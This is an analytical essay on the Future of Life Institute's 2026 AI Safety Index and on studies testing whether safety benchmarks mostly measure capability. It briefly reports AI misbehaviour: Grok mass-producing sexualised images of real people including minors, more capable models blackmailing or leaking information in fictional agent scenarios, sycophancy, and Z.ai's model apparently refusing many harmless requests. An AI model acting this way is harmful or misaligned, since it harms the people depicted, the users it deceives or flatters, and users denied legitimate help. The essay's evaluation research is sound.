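The Future of Life Institute publishes its AI Safety Index twice a year. The July 2026 edition covers nine companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI from the United States and Britain, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek from China, and Mistral from France. The institute grouped its evidence under 37 indicators in six domains.

| Domain | Indicators | What it covers |
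|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, outside testing, rewards for finding flaws |
| Current Harms | 9 | Safety benchmarks, watermarks, privacy, incidents, military use |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | Published rules for identifying and managing severe risks |
| Existential Safety | 4 | Plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds people |
| Governance & Accountability | 4 | Company structure and protection for whistleblowers |
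| Information Sharing | 10 | Openness about models, risks and incidents, and conduct towards regulators |

Seven reviewers graded the companies. They include Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, Sneha Revanur, who founded the youth campaign group Encode, and David Krueger, who blamed his own community for diluting the word "safety" in his history of the term. Each reviewer graded only the domains that matched their expertise. The institute converted the letter grades to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, averaged them within each domain, and then averaged the six domain scores with equal weight. Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+, and Mistral last with 0.33, an F.

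Weighting the six domains equally is also a decision about what counts as AI safety. Current Harms has nine indicators and Existential Safety has four, but each domain makes up a sixth of the total. If every indicator counted equally, Current Harms would make up 24% of the total and Existential Safety 11%. The institute sets no weights within a domain, so one reviewer could grade Current Harms mainly on benchmarks and another mainly on lawsuits.

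The two domains also use different kinds of evidence. Current Harms is about results, including scores on four collections of benchmarks, whether users can remove a model's safeguards by retraining it, whether the company watermarks AI-made content, and how it treats users' data. In 2026 the institute added two indicators, one for serious incidents and the company's response to them, and one for military use. Existential Safety is about preparation for systems that don't exist yet. Reviewers looked for a credible strategy, controls on models that the company uses internally, published research, and support for outside researchers, and they gave no company more than a D+.

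The Current Harms domain only partly matches what the present-harm community studies. Its benchmarks include whether a model refuses expert questions about viruses and whether it lies under pressure, both of which interest people who worry about catastrophe. Some of the benchmarks test for bias, but the domain has no indicator for discrimination in hiring or lending.

### The same grades under two definitions

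Readers can use the Index to score the same companies under a narrow and a broad definition of AI safety. The Risk Assessment, Safety Frameworks and Existential Safety domains come closest to the narrow definition, so their average can serve as a narrow score. Including Current Harms in the average gives a broad score. Both scores leave out governance and information sharing, which aren't specific to either community.

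| Company | Current Harms | Risk Assessment, Safety Frameworks, Existential Safety | Narrow average | Broad average | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- (2.7) | C+, B-, D+ | 2.10 | 2.25 | +0.15 |
| OpenAI | C (2.0) | C+, C+, D+ | 1.97 | 1.98 | +0.01 |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.0) | C+, C, D | 1.77 | 1.83 | +0.06 |
| Meta | D- (0.7) | D+, C-, F | 1.00 | 0.93 | −0.07 |
| xAI | F (0) | D-, D, F | 0.57 | 0.43 | −0.14 |
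| Z.ai | C- (1.7) | F, D-, F | 0.23 | 0.60 | +0.37 |
| Alibaba Cloud | C- (1.7) | F, D-, F | 0.23 | 0.60 | +0.37 |
| DeepSeek | D- (0.7) | F, F, F | 0 | 0.18 | +0.18 |
| Mistral | F (0) | F, F, F | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Z.ai and Alibaba gain the most from the broad definition, about one step on the letter scale. They beat Meta by a full point and xAI by 1.7 on Current Harms alone, but trail both on the narrow average. Anthropic leads under either definition, and the scores of OpenAI and Google DeepMind hardly change.

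These averages are approximate, because the institute publishes domain grades only as letters and seems to round down. Anthropic's 2.66 counts as a C+, although it is closer to the 2.7 of a B-, and averaging the letters across all six domains gives every company between 0.06 and 0.31 less than its published total. An F can stand for anything from 0 to just under 0.7, so the true narrow average could be nearly 0.8 for Z.ai and Alibaba, and anywhere from 0.57 to almost 1.0 for xAI. xAI may not actually lead the two Chinese companies on this average. Meta's lead over all three holds even in the worst case, and so does the order on Current Harms.

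The ranking also depends on how each category is weighted. With Current Harms at a quarter of the score, Meta ranks ahead of Z.ai and Alibaba. Both companies would overtake Meta if that weight rose above about 43%, and a rating designed by people who care most about present harms could easily weight it that heavily.

The safety-credit charge has some support here. AIR-Bench, one of the four benchmark collections, measures how often a model properly refuses prohibited requests, which is content moderation in the sense used in this dispute. Z.ai scored 0.94, the highest of the eight companies with results. Chinese law requires AI companies to label AI-generated content, so all three Chinese companies met the indicator for watermarking text. Google DeepMind was the only Western company that did. Neither result shows that Z.ai could control a much more capable model. The Future of Life Institute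 called deferring entirely to government guidance "complete passivity" on existential safety.

Current Harms made up roughly a third of Z.ai's published total, compared with less than a fifth of Anthropic's. Few readers will be misled, since Z.ai's overall grade is still only a D- and the institute prints the domain grades next to it. Readers are more likely to be misled when a company does better on Current Harms. A company with an A in that domain and Fs in the other three would average 1.0 under the broad definition, slightly ahead of Meta, and 0 under the narrow one.

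### A broad score can also punish

xAI's F for Current Harms did not come from its benchmark results, which were almost the same as Google DeepMind's. Both companies scored 0.87 on HELM Safety, a set of five tests from Stanford, 0.77 on AIR-Bench and 0.57 on TrustLLM, which covers truthfulness, fairness and privacy among other things. xAI did better than Google DeepMind on the fourth collection, from the Center for AI Safety. Google DeepMind still got a C.

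The difference between them probably came from the incident record. Reviewers criticised xAI because its chatbot, Grok, had mass-produced sexualised images of real people, including minors. The evidence they received included researchers' estimate that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in under two weeks, around 23,000 of them depicting children. This was a failure of content moderation, which counts against xAI only under the broad definition, so xAI would have looked better if safety ratings had left moderation out.

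Meta's D- is harder to interpret because the institute had no results for the company's new model, Muse Spark, on any of the four collections. Reviewers had to rely on other evidence. One reviewer called Meta "notorious" for problems with children's safety and cited a $375 million jury finding against it. The grade may partly reflect the missing results, but nobody outside the panel can tell how much because individual grades are confidential.

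### Complaints in both directions

The Future of Life Institute admits that its Current Harms domain "likely understates the true scope of harm" because it relies on benchmarks and documented incidents. It lists harms that benchmarks miss or that are hard to compare between companies: psychosis and self-harm linked to chatbots, wrongful deaths, people's declining ability to think for themselves, effects on schools, concentrated power and environmental damage. It recommends treating good benchmark results as a minimum. This is a problem for the present-harm community, because even a rating with a separate domain for current harms may measure them poorly.

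The same community could find support in the Risk Assessment domain. One reviewer complained that companies use an "overly narrow definition of dangerous capabilities" and don't discuss how they choose which risks to test for. The reviewer called the usual focus "out of touch with the reality of risks (including death)". A company can test thoroughly whether its chatbot helps with bioweapons and do well in this domain without studying how the chatbot affects suicidal users.

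A reviewer argued that the largest harms so far, including psychosis, suicide and cyberattacks, arguably occur when alignment works "too well", because the model flatters its users or does what malicious people ask. "Alignment" here has the looser, commercial sense that Krueger described.

The catastrophic-risk community also has grounds for complaint, because Existential Safety, the weakest domain for the industry as a whole, makes up only a sixth of the total. If Anthropic got an F in that domain and nothing else changed, its total would fall by about 0.2 to 0.3, to roughly 2.4, which is still above OpenAI's 2.28.

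### Separating safety from capability

A rating can also mislead if its benchmark measures something other than safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested whether popular safety benchmarks mostly measured how capable a model was. If so, a company could train a bigger model, get a higher "safety" score, and announce progress on safety without having worked on it. The paper called this safetywashing, a more technical sense of the word than the one critics use for companies' warnings about catastrophe. Several of the researchers, including Dan Hendrycks, worked at the Center for AI Safety.

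Their method had three steps:

1. They gave 26 chat models twelve tests of general ability, such as school mathematics, medical questions and common-sense reasoning. They put the results in a table, with a row for each model and a column for each test, and rescaled every column to have the same average and spread.
2. They reduced the twelve columns to one number per model. Models that do well at mathematics usually do well at medicine too, so the columns tend to rise and fall together. Principal component analysis finds the weighted combination of columns along which the models differ most. If B is the rescaled table and PC₁ is the list of weights, a model's capability score is its entry in B · PC₁. This one number captured 70.8% of the variation in the results.
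3. They ranked the models by capability score and by each safety benchmark, with higher always meaning safer, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings.

A Spearman correlation is 100% when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −100% when one is the reverse of the other. The formula is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. For example, five models might rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. Four of the models have ranks that differ by one place, so Σd² is 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 80%.

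For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues treated any correlation below 40% as low. As a check, they compared the safety results with the computing power used in training, and mostly found the same pattern.

The 2024 paper "Safetywashing" proposes defining AI safety, for machine learning research, as a set of goals that are "empirically separable from generic capabilities advancements". Under this definition, research on a problem that would shrink anyway as models improve does not count as safety work, however severe the harm.

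### Which benchmarks passed

About half of the benchmarks turned out to be closely tied to general capability.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on scalable oversight | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer, often called alignment | 78.7% |
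| GPQA | Graduate-level science, used in research on scalable oversight | 77.7% |
| BBQ, clear questions | Answering correctly when the text settles the matter | 76.8% |
| Winogender | Gender bias in working out whom a pronoun refers to | 75.6% |
| Discrim-Eval | Unequal treatment in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| ToxiGen | Hate speech | 30.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | American stereotypes | 28.5% |
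| Jailbreaks written by people | Resisting prompts that try to get round the rules | −31.4% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Not falling back on a stereotype when the text settles nothing | −37.3% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Neither community's definition matches this division. Most of the bias and toxicity benchmarks passed, so work on them would count as safety research even though the narrow definition excludes it. The benchmarks for alignment with human preferences and for scalable oversight failed, although these are two of the catastrophic-risk community's main research topics. Hazardous weapons knowledge, which both definitions include, increased as models became more capable, and so did sycophancy.

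This result complicates the safety-credit charge. Benchmarks for resistance to jailbreaks and hate speech measure something close to content moderation, and scores on them did not simply improve with scale. A developer that does better on them has probably done some specific work, whereas a higher MT-Bench score may just reflect a more capable model. A company that cites MT-Bench as evidence of alignment gains could therefore be safetywashing in the technical sense. One that reports fewer successful jailbreaks is not, but, like the first, it may have done nothing about loss of control.

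Bias scores also depend heavily on the choice of test questions. The BBQ benchmark contains both ambiguous and clear questions. An ambiguous one might say only that a man and a woman often go to the gym together, then ask which of them is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell, and a model that picks the man may be relying on a stereotype. The clear questions add enough information to determine the answer, so a model can get them right by reading carefully. BBQ's designers included them as a comparison for the ambiguous ones, but Ren and colleagues found that Google DeepMind had reported results on them as a safety measure.

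They suggested that the confusion persists because people assume that whatever a safety team publishes must be about safety, companies like to report numbers that make them look responsible, and researchers describe capability work as safety to win grants. Because of this grant incentive, a large pool of money reserved for catastrophic risk could end up paying for mislabelled work, just as a broad budget line can.

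### Limits of the test

A correlation across models doesn't show what caused it. The companies that spend most on training may also spend most on making their models safe, so the two scores could rise together even if scale itself didn't make models safer. The comparison with computing power doesn't rule this out. A high correlation is also weak evidence about any particular technique, which might still make one model much safer than an otherwise identical one.

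Passing doesn't prove that a benchmark is good either, as Ren and colleagues acknowledged. A benchmark that gave models random scores would pass, because its correlation with capability would be near zero. "Separable" is also misleading for some of the benchmarks that passed. Scores on the weapons-knowledge benchmark correlate with capability about as strongly as ETHICS scores do, but negatively. Ren and colleagues accepted that benchmark because a company can't improve its score just by building a bigger model.

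Even a perfect version of the test would help set research priorities but wouldn't identify who gets hurt. If larger models make fewer biased decisions without special effort, researchers might reasonably work on something else, but a bank that uses an older model is still unfairly turning people away. Someone who defines safety as reducing harm would count helping those customers as safety work, whatever the correlation.

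The 2024 figures are also mainly of historical interest, because today's systems have long overtaken the models tested, which included Llama 3 and Mixtral. Even then, some results depended on the kind of model. On BBQ's ambiguous questions, the correlation was −37.3% for chat models but 30.8% for base models, which developers have not yet trained to converse.

### What later tests found

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent test, examined whether benchmarks that share a label, such as "bias" or "privacy", rank models in a similar order. It ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 for the main analysis after removing those with formatting problems or little variation. Rankings from benchmarks with the same safety label often agreed only weakly. Benchmarks for bias, ethics, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to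 capability benchmarks than to others with the same label, although the relationship with capability was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour.

BBQ accuracy, which combines the two kinds of question, tracked reasoning benchmarks more closely than other bias benchmarks. It is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model. If a buyer relies on it to check for racial bias, the score may instead reflect reading comprehension.

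The exceptions were benchmarks for refusing harmful requests and for over-refusal (turning down harmless ones), which measured something distinct from capability. Models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other. Moderation is therefore among the easier kinds of safety to separate from general ability, as long as the tester checks both, because a useless model that refused everything would get a perfect score for refusing harmful requests.

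Bias may be several different things, in which case a single score for it makes little sense. Desai and colleagues don't conclude that the other safety benchmarks are badly made. They found that the way a test is scored can matter more than its subject. Among the benchmarks they compared for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, those with the same scoring format had more similar results than those with the same label.

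Tests of AI agents, which take actions such as sending emails or running code, have similar problems. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared four agent-safety benchmarks, three of which ranked the same 18 models in different orders. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, came first on AgentHarm, which measures how far an agent gets with harmful tasks. It came last at recognising harmless behaviour on R-Judge, where a model reads records of an agent's actions and decides whether they were safe. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a weak model can score well because it is incompetent, which is the reverse of safetywashing.

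The link with capability also depended on how the researchers scored the same answers. On R-Judge, models' general knowledge had a correlation of 0.71 with a score that averages performance on safe and unsafe records, but only 0.16 with the ability to recognise safe ones. R-Judge's usual headline score is also flawed, because a program that answers "unsafe" every time gets 0.69, better than five of the 21 real models.

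Wang and colleagues also give a good reason to be cautious about small samples. Their results for seven models seemed to show a trade-off between R-Judge and AgentHarm, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was 0.02 with 18 models. In a first group of 21 models, the more capable ones were more likely to blackmail people or leak information in fictional scenarios, but the pattern was much weaker in a group of 40. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a review of 40 benchmarks, reports preliminary evidence from several of them that more capable models are easier to attack or misbehave more on their own. Whether capability makes agents more dangerous in general is still unsettled.

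### One test inside the Index

The Future of Life Institute cites the 2024 paper as its reason for including the Center for AI Safety's benchmarks, which test traits that do not automatically improve with scale. But BBQ accuracy makes up a fifth of the score in HELM Safety, another of the four benchmark collections the institute uses.

This affects Z.ai, the company that gains most from the broad definition. It scored a perfect 1.00 on BBQ and 0.81 on HELM Safety overall, just ahead of DeepSeek and well ahead of Mistral. Without BBQ, Z.ai's average falls to about 0.77, the lowest of the eight companies with results, while DeepSeek's rises to about 0.89 and Mistral's to about 0.81. Z.ai's weakest result was 0.46 on XSTest, which checks for over-refusal. That result and its top score for refusals on AIR-Bench suggest that its model refuses many harmless requests as well as harmful ones.

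Some of the BBQ results look like errors. Each question has three possible answers, so guessing would get about a third right, but Google DeepMind's model scored 0.00 and Mistral's 0.14. The most likely explanation is that the scoring program couldn't read the format of their answers. Google DeepMind's published average of 0.87 matches the average of its other four results. Including the zero would have lowered it to 0.70. Mistral's published average does include its 0.14.

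Reviewers set their own weights, so no one can tell whether any of this changed a letter grade. But three companies' ranking on a "safety" measure depended on a bias test that seems to measure reasoning, and on whether a computer could read the answers.
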